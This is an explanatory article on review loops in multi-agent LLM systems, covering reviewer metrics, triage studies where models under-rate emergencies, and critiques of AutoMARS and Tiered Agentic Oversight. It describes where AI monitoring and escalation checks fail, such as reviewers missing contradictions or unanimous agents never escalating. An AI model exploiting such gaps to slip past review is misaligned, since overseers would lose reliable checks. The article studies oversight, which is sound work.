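# Review and self-correction loops in multi-agent LLM systems: how one AI agent catches and returns another's inconsistent conclusions

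## How a review loop works and how to tell whether it helps

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. An agent is an LLM given a role, instructions and often tools, such as a search engine or a database. Many systems split a job among several agents. A sub-agent handles one part and reports its conclusion to another agent. A supervisor has authority over sub-agents and can accept their work, return it or pass it upwards. A reviewer is whatever judges an answer, which can be the supervisor, a separate model, an ordinary program or the same model that wrote the answer.

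In a review loop, one agent reads another's answer and either accepts it or returns it with objections. If the reviewer objects, the first agent answers again, and the cycle repeats until the reviewer accepts or the system reaches a limit. Review loops are related to self-reflection, in which a model criticises its own answer, and to debate, in which several models criticise one another's answers. Developers add them because a model's conclusion does not always fit the evidence it has listed. However, each round takes extra computation, and a mistaken objection can lead the first agent to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

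### One case through the loop

In a constructed example, a city wants 1,000 industrial sites rated as low, medium or high risk and gives the job to a team of agents. One site is a chemical store beside a primary school. A sub-agent reads the inspection file and reports four facts: the store holds eight tonnes of flammable solvent, the playground starts 60 metres from its wall, the sprinklers failed their last test, and the site has had no accident in eleven years. The sub-agent then rates the overall risk as low.

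The supervisor compares the rating with the facts. On the city's scale, "low" means that an accident would harm nobody outside the fence, but a solvent fire with no working sprinklers could reach the playground. The supervisor explains this contradiction in its reply, because "try again" alone would leave the sub-agent to guess what was wrong. It then returns the case and requires the sub-agent to write down, for each hazard, what could happen and who is within reach before giving a rating.

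This constraint sets the order of the work but does not dictate the rating. Some evidence supports this wording. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 11 open models reconsider their answers to yes-or-no reading questions under five instructions. As the instructions pushed models harder to switch answers, harmful changes increased more than helpful ones.

The sub-agent tries again. If it considers the solvent, the sprinklers and the school and concludes "high", the supervisor accepts. If it concludes "medium" but has skipped the sprinklers, the supervisor returns the case once more and points out the omission. If it concludes "low" a third time, the supervisor stops and escalates the case to a higher agent or a person. Without this limit, the two agents could repeat the same objection and answer indefinitely.

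### Why a model can list dangers and still answer "low risk"

The chemical store example is invented, but a real system has shown the same fault. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool. In one asthma case, the tool named early warning signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

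The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) gives the wording of the answers. The patient had wheezed for twelve hours, with low blood oxygen, raised carbon dioxide and a peak flow of 320 against a personal best of 520. In 13 of 16 variations of this case, the tool recommended something less urgent than the emergency department. In one answer, it called the condition "unstable" but still suggested seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The explanations relied on the reassuring facts that the patient could speak in full sentences and was not straining the neck muscles to breathe. In the chemical-store file, the eleven years without an accident provide the same kind of reassurance.

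The tool, which ran on a version of GPT-5 mini with reasoning on, under-rated emergencies in cases where the danger was still developing. The widely reported figure of 51.6% of emergencies under-rated comes from 33 of 64 responses about two conditions, asthma and a diabetic crisis, and 28 of the 33 concerned asthma. The tool did not under-rate any emergencies in 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta.

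The question format may explain part of the gap between explanation and rating. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times per model in each of two formats, multiple choice (A to D) and free text. In multiple choice, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models were right in both formats.

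However, the second half of the same paper reports that on the 60 original cases, with six models, free-text rewrites scored slightly worse than the original form (78.7% against 81.8%). On the four clearest emergencies, under-rating rose from 17% to 50%. In every one of those free-text "errors", the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the graders had to count as "within 24–48 hours". So a rating can go wrong when prose is converted to a label, and removing the label only leaves that conversion to whoever reads the prose.

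Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined three small open models (Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and Qwen3-8B) to find where the information gets lost. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity while the models processed a case. It separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, scoring 0.95 to 1.00 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. At the position where the model outputs its answer letter, the medical features they had identified were inactive, the urgency signal was weaker, and features linked to the multiple-choice instructions dominated. This could plausibly explain how a model can detect an emergency internally and still output the wrong letter, but the evidence is only a correlation. Gemma 12B scored higher with letters than in free text, so a weaker signal does not by itself produce a wrong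 answer.

A simpler cause of inconsistency is that small slips compound over a long chain of judgments. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has a procedure for rating how far bias may distort a clinical trial. An assessor answers 22 questions, fixed rules turn the answers into a risk rating for each of five areas, and the worst area sets the overall rating. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer the questions and also give the ratings directly. They then applied the rules to each model's answers to check whether its ratings followed from them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost always recognised which questions applied (98.88%) and took the worst area as its overall rating (99.64%). Its area ratings followed from its own answers in 87.61% of cases, but it was consistent from start to finish in only 45.13%.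 Multiplying its consistency rates for the five areas gives about 47%, so compounding accounts for nearly all of the drop.

The fault also occurs outside medicine. Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, checked transcripts of three models in AI safety tests and found reasoning that did not match the answer in 0% to 26% of them, depending on the model and the test. The highest rate was for Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions, but that model provides only a summary of its reasoning, so some of those mismatches may be gaps in the summary.

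A supervisor has to check the content of a rating, because tone and stated confidence are poor guides to whether the rating is bad. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares cases where one model reached opposite answers to the same question. The step-by-step text in those cases was 96% as similar as in two runs with the same answer, and GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning reliably changed along with its answer. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated 23 emergencies too low and stated high confidence in all 23, as they did in nearly everything else.

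### Three faults a reviewer can look for

A reviewer can check whether an answer is consistent with itself, with the file, and with general knowledge. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) use short medical examples to distinguish these three kinds of inconsistency in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*

**Logical inconsistency** is a contradiction inside the answer. Their example is a text that describes kidney function as normal but then adjusts a dose for kidney impairment. The original chemical-store report has this fault, because the facts it lists rule out its rating. The reviewer needs only the answer and the meaning of the scale to find it. Santano distinguishes two common forms. In "reasoning reversal", the answer contradicts the conclusion reached in the reasoning. In "reasoning abandonment", the agent raises specific concerns in its reasoning but ignores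 them in its answer, as the sub-agent did with the sprinklers.

**Contextual inconsistency** is a conflict between a report and the evidence supplied. If the sub-agent had written that the sprinklers work, its report might still be internally consistent, and only a reviewer with the inspection file would see the error. The same is true of a report that leaves out the school. A supervisor that receives only summaries cannot catch either mistake.

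A **factual contradiction** is a conflict with general knowledge. For example, a claim that solvent vapour cannot catch fire at room temperature may contradict nothing in the file, so the reviewer has to know already that it is false or look it up.

Evidence suggests that models often miss contradictions inside an answer. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave sixteen open models chains of inference, some with a premise that contradicted the rest. The models usually followed the valid-looking chain to its end and answered "True". None of the models tuned for reasoning reached 95% on detecting the contradiction. Santano used a stronger checker, Claude Opus 4.6, on 60 labelled transcripts. It found 75% of the reversals and 62% of the abandonments, but correctly labelled none of the five transcripts whose reasoning went in two incompatible directions. In Jang and colleagues' study, the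 automated judge agreed least with human annotators on this fault.

An answer can also be consistent and still false. Suppose the owner emptied the store in May, the inspector recorded that, and the owner refilled it in June. A rating of "low" is then wrong, because the children next door are in danger, but it fits the report, the file and general knowledge, so rereading would not reveal the error.

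A mistaken habit of judgment also produces consistent but wrong conclusions across many cases. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) tested models on statements about medical risk. Their accuracy stayed below 27%, while their consistency across repeated answers averaged 0.85. The models tended to equate risk with frequency, so they ranked common but minor pain at an injection site above a rare heart attack. A sub-agent with that habit would rate every dangerous site with a clean accident record as low risk, and a supervisor that only compared its reports with one another would find no inconsistency.

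A correct label can also rest on the wrong evidence. In the trial-bias test, Huang and colleagues counted 32% to 48% of all predictions as correct labels with poor supporting quotations. That share depends heavily on how closely a quotation must match the expert's. For Gemini 3 Flash, it ranges from 3.1% under the loosest threshold to 46.5% under the strictest, so the share is weak evidence that the models were guessing.

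A reviewer that finds a fault must also decide whether it changes the conclusion. A warehouse full of table salt may still deserve a "low" rating even if its sprinklers are broken. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests this distinction using errors planted in a simulator that recommends designs for computer systems. In half of the problems the error changed which design was best, and in the other half the recommendation still held. Thirteen models, all at high reasoning effort, had to choose a design. About a quarter of the responses that correctly identified the error still picked the wrong design. Even GPT-6 Astra, which identified the error nearly every time, abandoned some sound recommendations. A supervisor that returns every report containing a fault will likewise send back some sound conclusions.

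### Measuring a reviewer

If the sub-agents get 950 of the city's 1,000 ratings right, and the supervisor rejects 80% of the 50 wrong ratings and 10% of the right ones, it makes 40 true flags and 95 false flags. In this example, the second attempt fixes 60% of the flagged ratings that were wrong and ruins 20% of those that were right. The table shows the usual measures for these numbers. The ten miscorrections among the wrong ratings that stay wrong are a further assumption.

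| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of wrong answers that the reviewer rejects | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| False-rejection rate | Share of correct answers that the reviewer rejects | 95 of 950 (10%) |
| Precision | Share of rejections that fall on wrong answers | 40 of 135 (30%) |
| Repair | A revision turns a wrong answer into a correct one | 24 of 40 true flags (60%) |
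| Miscorrection | A revision replaces a wrong answer with another wrong one | 10 of 40 true flags (25%) |
| Damage | A revision turns a correct answer into a wrong one | 19 of 95 false flags (20%) |
| Uptake | Share of objections that change the answer carried forward | 53 of 135 (39%) |

In the remaining 82 flagged cases, the sub-agent repeats its old rating. For the chemical store, changing the rating from "low" to "high" is a repair, and changing it to "medium" is a miscorrection.

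This supervisor catches four in five errors and wrongly rejects only one in ten good ratings, yet seven in ten of its objections are mistaken. Its precision is low because good ratings outnumber bad ones 19 to 1, and wrongly rejecting even a small share of them produces many false flags.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) measured these quantities on 100 olympiad mathematics problems, of which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 unaided. When the same model reviewed its own solutions, it rejected 41 of the 48 wrong ones and 18 of the 52 right ones (85% recall, 69% precision). A reviewer from another developer, gpt-oss-20b, rejected 27 wrong solutions and one right one (56% recall, 96% precision). Accuracy rose to 58% with self-review and 64% with gpt-oss-20b, so choosing between them by recall alone would have selected the less effective reviewer.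 A third, weak reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, rejected two solutions and left accuracy at 52%.

### The condition for a gain in accuracy

Of the outcomes in the table, only repair and damage change the number of correct answers. Each repair adds one, and each instance of damage removes one. A miscorrection leaves a wrong answer wrong, and an ignored objection leaves the answer unchanged.

To count the repairs, start with the share of answers that are wrong, keep the part that the reviewer rejects, and keep the part of those that the second attempt fixes. The damage follows in the same way from the correct answers. Review therefore raises accuracy when

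**share wrong × recall × repair rate > share correct × false-rejection rate × damage rate**

Here the repair rate is the share of true flags that lead to a repair, and the damage rate is the share of false flags that lead to damage. With the city's numbers, the left side is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.024, and the right side is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.019. Out of 1,000 ratings, the loop repairs 24 and damages 19, a net gain of 5 that raises accuracy from 95.0% to 95.5%.

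That is a small gain for 135 second attempts. A rise in the false-rejection rate from 10% to 13% would erase it. At the 35% that Tanveer measured for self-review, all else equal, the city would lose more than 40 correct ratings. A repair rate of 60% is also optimistic. In the same experiment, 44% of gpt-oss-20b's true flags led to repairs, and at that rate the city would lose about one correct rating overall. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) tested models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics and science questions, and found that most changed answers were wrong in each of their 14 main settings.

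*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the condition in a form that shows why good systems are hard to improve. The correction rate, here 48%, is recall times the repair rate. The corruption rate, here 2%, is the false-rejection rate times the damage rate. For a gain, the correction rate must exceed the corruption rate times the ratio of correct to wrong initial answers. That ratio is 3 when 75% of answers start out correct and 19 when 95% do, so at 95% the city's loop needs a correction rate above 38%. If the corruption rate passed 1 in 19, about 5.3%, the loop would leave the city worse off even if the reviewer fixed every error.

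In Zhang's data, Llama-3.1-8B on school arithmetic and Llama-3.1-70B on reading questions each fixed 35% of their wrong answers when asked to reconsider. The small model also changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 5.4% for the large model. Even so, the small model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points while the large one's fell by 1.1, because the small model started with only 17% of its answers right and the large one with 89%.

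An evaluation should count both the errors a review corrects and the errors it introduces, because the overall change in accuracy doesn't show them separately. Hwang and colleagues gave their models a review turn with no new evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of 2 that makes the review look as if it had almost no effect.

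The rates also depend on which models are paired. Reitich gave one model's worked solutions to a second model before the second model solved the same arithmetic problems. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4% when it saw Mistral's solutions, while Mistral's rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when it saw Llama's. Developers therefore have to measure the rates with the models and task they plan to use.

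Extra rounds can raise accuracy only so far, because each one also corrupts some correct answers. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if each round corrects and corrupts answers at constant rates, accuracy approaches a limit equal to the correction rate divided by the sum of the two rates. For the city, that is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.02), or 96%. Each round closes half of the remaining distance, from 95.0% to 95.5% to 95.75%. If the sub-agents had started above 96%, the same supervisor would have lowered their accuracy towards it. Assuming constant rates is probably optimistic, since the errors left after one round are the ones that the reviewer missed or the sub-agent could not fix.

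### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

So far every wrong rating has counted the same, but some do more harm to the city than others. A safe warehouse rated "high" leads to an unnecessary inspection, while a chemical store rated "low" may lead to deaths.

Suppose that all 50 wrong ratings are missed dangers, that all 19 damaged ratings are safe sites raised to "high", and that a missed danger does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. The loop then prevents 24 × 10 = 240 units of harm and causes 19. Even if the supervisor rejected 40% of the correct ratings and damaged 76 of them, the loop would prevent 164 more units of harm than it caused. Accuracy would fall by more than five percentage points, so a city that looked only at accuracy would switch the loop off.

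A review loop can also raise accuracy and still do harm if the supervisor persuades sub-agents to drop correct warnings. Suppose 4 of the 24 repairs correct low ratings of dangerous sites and the other 20 remove false alarms, while 6 of the 19 damaged ratings are dangerous sites marked down on the second attempt and the other 13 are new false alarms. Accuracy still rises by 5 ratings, but the city has 2 more missed dangers and 7 fewer false alarms. With a missed danger weighted at ten times a false alarm, that is a net loss of 13 units.

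Zhang's formula accounts for this by subtracting the weighted damage and the cost of the extra computation from the repairs. With the city's 24 repairs and 19 damaged ratings, and ignoring computation, the loop does more harm than good once the average damaged rating matters more than about 1.26 times as much as the average repair. Zhang's experiments use only equal weights, so they do not show which loops would still help under unequal ones.

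Real systems make both kinds of error at once. In the 480 responses to cases with a single correct answer, Ramaswamy and colleagues found 43 ratings that were too low and 119 that were too high. A supervisor told to look for missed dangers could have caught the 43 low ratings, but it would have left the 119 high ones alone and could have added to them.

Escalation changes the calculation because flagged cases go to a person, so the sub-agent can't change a correct rating to a wrong one. In the example, the person reads 135 files instead of 1,000 and finds 40 real errors. Precision now determines the person's workload, and recall determines how many errors go unseen, which is 10 here. Raising recall from 80% to 90% would catch 5 more errors. If missing one error is as bad as ten needless inspections, that improvement would justify up to 50 more needless inspections.

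## AutoMARS: a reflection agent that sends a risk comparison back

AutoMARS is a multi-agent system that compares two places and identifies which one poses more risk to a supply chain. A company could use it when choosing a county for a warehouse. Quan, Liu and colleagues (*AutoMARS*, 2026) describe its prompts, follow one comparison that the reviewer sent back, and measure how often repeated runs agree. They worked with counties around Atlanta, Georgia. In the main tests every agent ran on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025; the paper does not give the reasoning setting.

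### The agents and the loop

A manager agent plans the work and writes the comparison. Four domain agents collect the evidence with 13 tools between them. The census agent has five tools, for population, income, jobs and industry. The disaster agent has four, for federal disaster declarations, modelled hazard scores, climate records and storms. The environment agent has three, for air quality, industrial sites and social vulnerability. The traffic agent has one, a database of road accidents.

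The published algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The manager reads the request and everything reported so far, then chooses which domain agents to run.
2. Those agents work in parallel. Each calls its tools until it needs no more data, then writes a report.
3. The system adds the reports to a shared record.
4. The reflection agent reviews the record. If it accepts the assessment, the run ends. Otherwise it names the missing or inconsistent parts, and the manager starts again at step 1.

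The manager can revise its text without running any domain agent again. The reflection agent's prompt forbids it to do any analysis of its own, and tells it to accept an assessment if:

- the assessment refers meaningfully to all required domains;
- it explicitly identifies a clear higher-risk location;
- consistent evidence from the domains supports the conclusion.

A program with fixed rules could roughly check the first two. Only the third concerns the reasoning, and none of them covers whether the evidence is true or whether the figures for the two places are comparable. The reflection agent also has no tools, so it can find a contradiction in the record but cannot look up the correct figure when a domain agent gets one wrong.

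The second condition rules out a tie. If two counties are about equally risky, the reflection agent would have to send back the correct answer, that the evidence does not separate them. The manager could then satisfy the condition only by overstating a small difference. The rule simplifies ranking, because AutoMARS sorts longer lists of counties through pairwise comparisons, but sorting algorithms can also handle ties. They have more trouble with circular verdicts, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. The sort would still produce a ranking, and Quan and colleagues report no check for such circles.

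The published algorithm stops only when the reflection agent accepts. It includes no maximum number of rounds and no way to pass a case to a person or to a higher tier like the one in the next section's medical system. The software may have a limit that the published version leaves out.

Repeated reviews give an unfixed fault more chances to get through. If the reflection agent spots a certain fault in 80% of readings and the manager never fixes it, the fault has a 20% chance of getting through on the first reading. Its chance of getting through within five readings is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, if the readings are independent. They are probably not fully independent, but AutoMARS runs at a temperature of 1, at which a model's replies vary, so the agent can catch a fault on one reading and miss it on the next.

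### Paulding County and Cobb County

The case that Quan and colleagues follow compares two neighbouring counties. Paulding has about 174,000 residents, and the census figures imply about 770,000 for Cobb. The domain agents returned this evidence, among other figures:

| Domain | Measure | Paulding | Cobb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Residents with three or more risk factors | 12.13% (about 22,000) | 14.96% (about 115,000) |
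| Disaster | Modelled overall risk score | 69.97 | 94.37 |
| Disaster | Modelled expected annual loss score | 79.52 | 95.85 |
| Disaster | Federal disaster declarations since 2020 | 6 | 4 |
| Disaster | Severe weather events in 2023 | 355 (2 deaths) | 319 (1 death) |
| Environment | Fine particles in the air | No measurement | 10.82 µg/m³ |
| Environment | Industrial plants | About 7 | About 30 |
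| Environment | Chemical facilities | About 1 | About 35 |
| Traffic | Crashes in 2023 | 13 | 606 |
| Traffic | "Severe/fatal" crashes in 2023 | 0 | 18 |

The manager concluded that all four domains pointed the same way and named Cobb as the higher-risk county.

The reflection agent sent this comparison back with two objections. The manager's interpretation of the modelled hazard scores was inconsistent with its interpretation of the disaster declarations and recorded events, in which Paulding often looked worse. The crash figures covered only one year and were not adjusted for population or traffic volume. The reflection agent did not treat either problem as invalidating the analysis. It told the manager to settle the hazard question by comparing numbers, reconsider the role of the traffic evidence, and keep the overall structure.

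The manager then removed the verbal categories it had attached to the hazard scores and compared only the numbers. It acknowledged that Paulding had more declarations but gave more weight to Cobb's higher scores. It treated the crash data with caution and left them out of the main weighting. The manager named Cobb again in its revised assessment, and the reflection agent accepted it.

Both objections changed the manager's reasons but not its verdict. If only the name of the county is carried forward, the review had no effect on the answer. The new text was still somewhat better than the old one, because the manager stopped relying on weak evidence even though that evidence supported its conclusion. But dropping one domain was unlikely to reverse a verdict that the other three supported, and the instruction to keep the structure made a reversal even less likely.

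The hazard objection received a less thorough response. A model of expected losses and a count of recent declarations measure different things, so both can be right even when they support opposite conclusions. The manager chose the scores, and the published account does not explain why the two measures differ.

### Problems that the review left in place

The objection about population also applies to evidence that the reflection agent accepted. The hazard scores come from the National Risk Index of FEMA, the US disaster agency. According to FEMA's *Exposure*, a page on the index's method, a county with more people and more valuable buildings exposed to hazards gets higher expected-loss and risk scores. So the manager set aside the crash counts because they ignored county size, then relied on scores that also rise with size. FEMA's *National Risk Index Resources* describes a size-adjusted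 alternative, the expected annual loss rate, which is the share of a community's total value that it can expect to lose in a year.

Adjusting for population nearly eliminates the gap in industrial plants. Cobb has about 30 and Paulding about 7, but both counties have about four per 100,000 residents. Cobb still has far more chemical facilities per resident, and a slightly larger share of its people have three or more risk factors. Cobb may well be the riskier county, though by less than it appears from the raw totals.

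Whether to adjust depends on the question. A relief agency planning for a whole county needs totals, while a company with one warehouse needs to know the chance that something hits it. The condensed prompts that Quan and colleagues publish do not specify which kind of risk the agents should compare.

The manager also cited particle pollution in Cobb as a sign of higher risk, but the tool had found no measurements for Paulding, so the evidence could not show that Cobb's air was worse. In the published account, the reflection agent did not object. The manager and the reflection agent were the same model, and Quan and colleagues note that using one model both to write and to judge may introduce shared biases.

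The crash data had worse problems than the reflection agent identified. They come from the dataset described in *A Countrywide Traffic Accident Dataset* (Moosavi, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2019), which draws on live MapQuest and Bing traffic feeds, not a full count of police reports. The traffic agent found 606 crashes in Cobb County for 2023. The Cobb County Department of Transportation's *Cobb County Safety Action Plan* (2023) reports between 23,184 and 30,774 crashes a year from 2018 to 2022. The dates may explain part of the gap, since the version of the dataset used in *United States Road Accident Prediction using Random Forest Predictor* (2025) ends in March 2023. But even three months of a typical year would include about 6,500 crashes.

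The label "severe/fatal" is doubtful too. *The Weather Paradox* (2026) explains that severity in this dataset runs from 1 to 4 and measures the impact on traffic. If 18 of Cobb's crashes scored 4 and the rest scored 2, the average would be 2.06, the same as in the traffic agent's report. So the 18 "severe/fatal" crashes may be the ones that held up the most traffic. For comparison, the federal road-safety agency's *Traffic Safety Facts Georgia 2019-2023* (NHTSA, 2025) records 54 deaths on Cobb's roads in 2023.

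Adjusting for population would not have revealed any of this. Cobb would still have had about ten times as many recorded crashes per resident as Paulding, and the comparison would have looked sounder. The manager was right to give the traffic evidence less weight, but the main reason to do so was not in the record the reflection agent could read.

### Stability and accuracy

Quan and colleagues tested whether AutoMARS gives the same answer when it repeats a comparison. They chose three pairs of counties and ran each pair 20 times in each order, for 120 runs in all. The system rated Fulton above Cobb and DeKalb above Henry every time. It rated Gwinnett above Clayton in all 20 runs with Clayton listed first, but in only 17 of 20 with Gwinnett listed first. Three exceptions are too few to tell whether the order matters.

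AutoMARS can store a model's replies and reuse them when the same prompt and context recur, which would produce agreement automatically. The paper does not say whether this feature was off during the tests, which makes these figures harder to interpret. The three dissenting runs suggest that, for that pair at least, the system was not just replaying stored answers.

The choice of pairs also helped. In a separate test, AutoMARS ranked the five central counties from 1 (lowest risk) to 5 (highest), first with GPT-5 in every role and then with the smaller GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. The table gives the average ranks over repeated runs.

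| Model in every role | Clayton | Cobb | Gwinnett | DeKalb | Fulton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

Fulton and Cobb are far apart here, as are Gwinnett and Clayton. The close pairs are Clayton with Cobb and DeKalb with Gwinnett, and the 20-run test included neither. GPT-5's averages and standard deviations for Clayton and Cobb are consistent with five runs in which Clayton ranked lowest three times and Cobb twice. That split is nearly even, but the reflection agent's second condition requires a clear higher-risk county every time. Someone who ran the comparison once would get a definite answer with no indication that the next run might reverse it.

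Quan and colleagues conclude from the similar rankings that the system is relatively insensitive to the size of the model. All three versions put Fulton at the top in every run. Nano, the smallest model, also put Clayton at the bottom in every run, while GPT-5 did not, but this greater consistency doesn't show that nano judged Clayton better. The test also changed the model for the manager, the domain agents and the reflection agent together, so it cannot show whether a weaker reviewer alone would have made a difference.

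Agreement between runs shows that a system is stable, but it is little evidence that the system is accurate. A program that always named the county with more residents would be perfectly stable, and it would have agreed with AutoMARS in 117 of the 120 runs. Population does not fully explain the answers, since AutoMARS ranks DeKalb above Cobb even though the two are almost the same size.

NHTSA counted 67 road deaths in Gwinnett and 37 in Clayton in 2023, which fits the verdict that Gwinnett is riskier. But Gwinnett had about 957,000 residents at the 2020 census and Clayton about 298,000, so there were roughly 7 deaths per 100,000 people in Gwinnett and 12 in Clayton. By that measure, Clayton is more dangerous. Running the comparison another 20 times would not settle whether to use total deaths or deaths per resident.

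Quan and colleagues do not check any verdict against the truth or a proxy for it, such as expert rankings or records of later disruptions, and they do not test the system without the reflection agent. The design features they do turn on and off affect speed. For example, running the domain agents in parallel cut the average run from 622 seconds to 327.

The AutoMARS paper does not report how often the reflection agent returned an assessment or how many rounds the runs took, so the agent's recall and false-rejection rate are unknown. It describes only one return, the Paulding and Cobb case. If the researchers kept logs of the 120 repeated runs, they could at least count how often the manager's final verdict differed from its first. To judge whether those changes made the verdict better or worse, they would still have to decide what counts as the riskier county.

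## Tiered Agentic Oversight: risk ratings in medical triage

Tiered Agentic Oversight (TAO) is a multi-agent system that judges the risk in medical cases and requests. Its senior agents see a case only when a junior agent asks for help, whereas the reviewer in AutoMARS reads every assessment before a run ends. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and reports tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which reason before they answer, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which does not. All three models are much weaker than the best models of December 2026.

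### Tiers, roles and ratings

TAO imitates the chain of command in a hospital, where a nurse calls a physician and the physician calls a specialist. When a case arrives, a recruiter agent lists the expertise it needs, such as pharmacy, cardiology or medical ethics. A router agent then places each expert in a tier:

- Tier 1 has up to three agents, who screen the case for obvious risks.
- Tier 2 has up to two, who review it in depth within their specialties.
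- Tier 3 has one, who handles complex or critical cases.

The roles vary with the case, so tier 1 may have a pharmacist in one case and a nurse in another. The "experts" are general-purpose models with different instructions.

Each agent returns four items: a risk level (low, medium, high or critical), a confidence score from 0 to 1, written reasons, and an escalation flag. The agent sets the flag to 1 to request review by a higher tier and to 0 otherwise. The prompt tells agents to escalate when they are unsure, when the risk is high, or when the case is complex or needs other expertise. Agents in the same tier can also discuss the case for up to three turns and agree on a joint flag.

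### The escalation rule

A case can move from one tier to the next if

**at least one agent in the tier sets its flag to 1, or the tier's joint flag is 1**

and if the next tier has an agent who accepts the case. One worried agent is therefore enough to make the request. The risk level and the confidence score do not enter the rule. If an agent rates a case "critical" but leaves its flag at 0, nothing happens unless a colleague raises one.

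A higher tier can refuse requests from the tier below. Tier 2 accepted 85.0% of requests from tier 1, and tier 3 accepted 70.1% of those from tier 2. Kim and colleagues do not report how many refusals were right, so these figures could reflect good filtering or missed dangers.

In the paper's description, a refused case returns to the lower tier with feedback. In the published algorithm, however, a refusal ends the loop and the case goes straight to the final decision agent. The lower tier may revise its conclusion during its discussion with the higher tier, but no later step makes it assess the case again. TAO's refusal is therefore weaker than the supervisor's return in the chemical-store example, which requires a second attempt.

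The final decision agent reads the original case, every opinion, summaries of the discussions and a few worked examples. It is prompted to weigh the opinions by tier, confidence and quality of reasoning, then give a final risk level and a recommendation, but it cannot send anything back.

### One patient through the tiers

Kim and colleagues follow one case from start to finish. A physician realises they prescribed the wrong medication the week before and asks for a 50-word text message apologising to the patient. The patient is a 21-year-old woman with kidney failure who has dialysis at home. She also has a pacemaker for a slow heartbeat and is in hospital with constipation and pain.

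The recruiter chose a pharmacist, an internal medicine physician and an expert in ethics or risk management. The pharmacist, in tier 1, rated the risk as high and flagged the case. The tier 2 agent accepted the case, praised the pharmacist's reasoning and asked for examples of drug interactions that could harm a dialysis patient. It also rated the risk as high and escalated the case. The tier 3 agent also accepted the case and asked for the names and doses of the drugs. The final decision agent raised the rating to "critical" and recommended an immediate investigation, steps to prevent a repeat, a report to regulators and legal advice.

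Some of this exchange was of little use. The physician's message did not include the drugs' names, so no agent could supply the details. Agents in both higher tiers phrased their advice as guidance for future cases, but the published algorithm does not carry feedback from one case to the next. The recommendation also leaves out the apology the physician had asked for.

Escalation worked here because the pharmacist recognised the danger at once. A case where tier 1 doesn't recognise the danger to the patient is a harder test of the rule.

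### When no agent raises the flag

Suppose the asthma patient from the ChatGPT Health test enters TAO. Three tier 1 agents notice that the patient can speak in full sentences, rate the risk as low with a confidence of 0.9, and leave their flags at 0. The escalation condition is false, so no tier 2 agent reads the case. The final decision agent receives the original file and could still notice the raised carbon dioxide, but its job is to combine the experts' opinions, which all agree in this case.

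Having three agents in tier 1 offers some protection, because a danger goes unflagged only if all three miss it. If each misses it 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. If they share the same blind spot, the figure stays near 20%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agents built on the same model may make correlated errors. Discussion could make this worse, because two agents that see no danger may persuade the third to withdraw its flag.

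Evidence from psychiatric cases suggests that a model's errors repeat. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, researchers sent each chatbot the same message three times. Agreement between its ratings was 0.971, where 1 is perfect. The researchers used a low temperature, which reduces variation, and TAO's agents have different roles, so the tier 1 agents would probably agree somewhat less.

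A rule that escalated low-confidence ratings would not help much either, since those chatbots were nearly always highly confident, even when they under-rated an emergency. TAO's data also suggest this, since its agents were more confident in cases where the system requested a human than in cases where it didn't. Confidence above 0.90 mostly went with high or critical ratings. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that TAO recognises high stakes even when it is confident. That may be right, but it also suggests that many requests concern dangers the agents have already recognised, while a doctor would add more in cases where the danger is hard to see.

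The flag also has only two values, which fits poorly with how models give medical advice. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let six models answer triage questions in free text, 60% of the answers made escalation conditional on information the model did not have. A typical answer told the patient to go to the emergency department if their blood sugar was above a certain level. A TAO agent giving the same advice would have to choose between 1 and 0 before anyone had measured the blood sugar.

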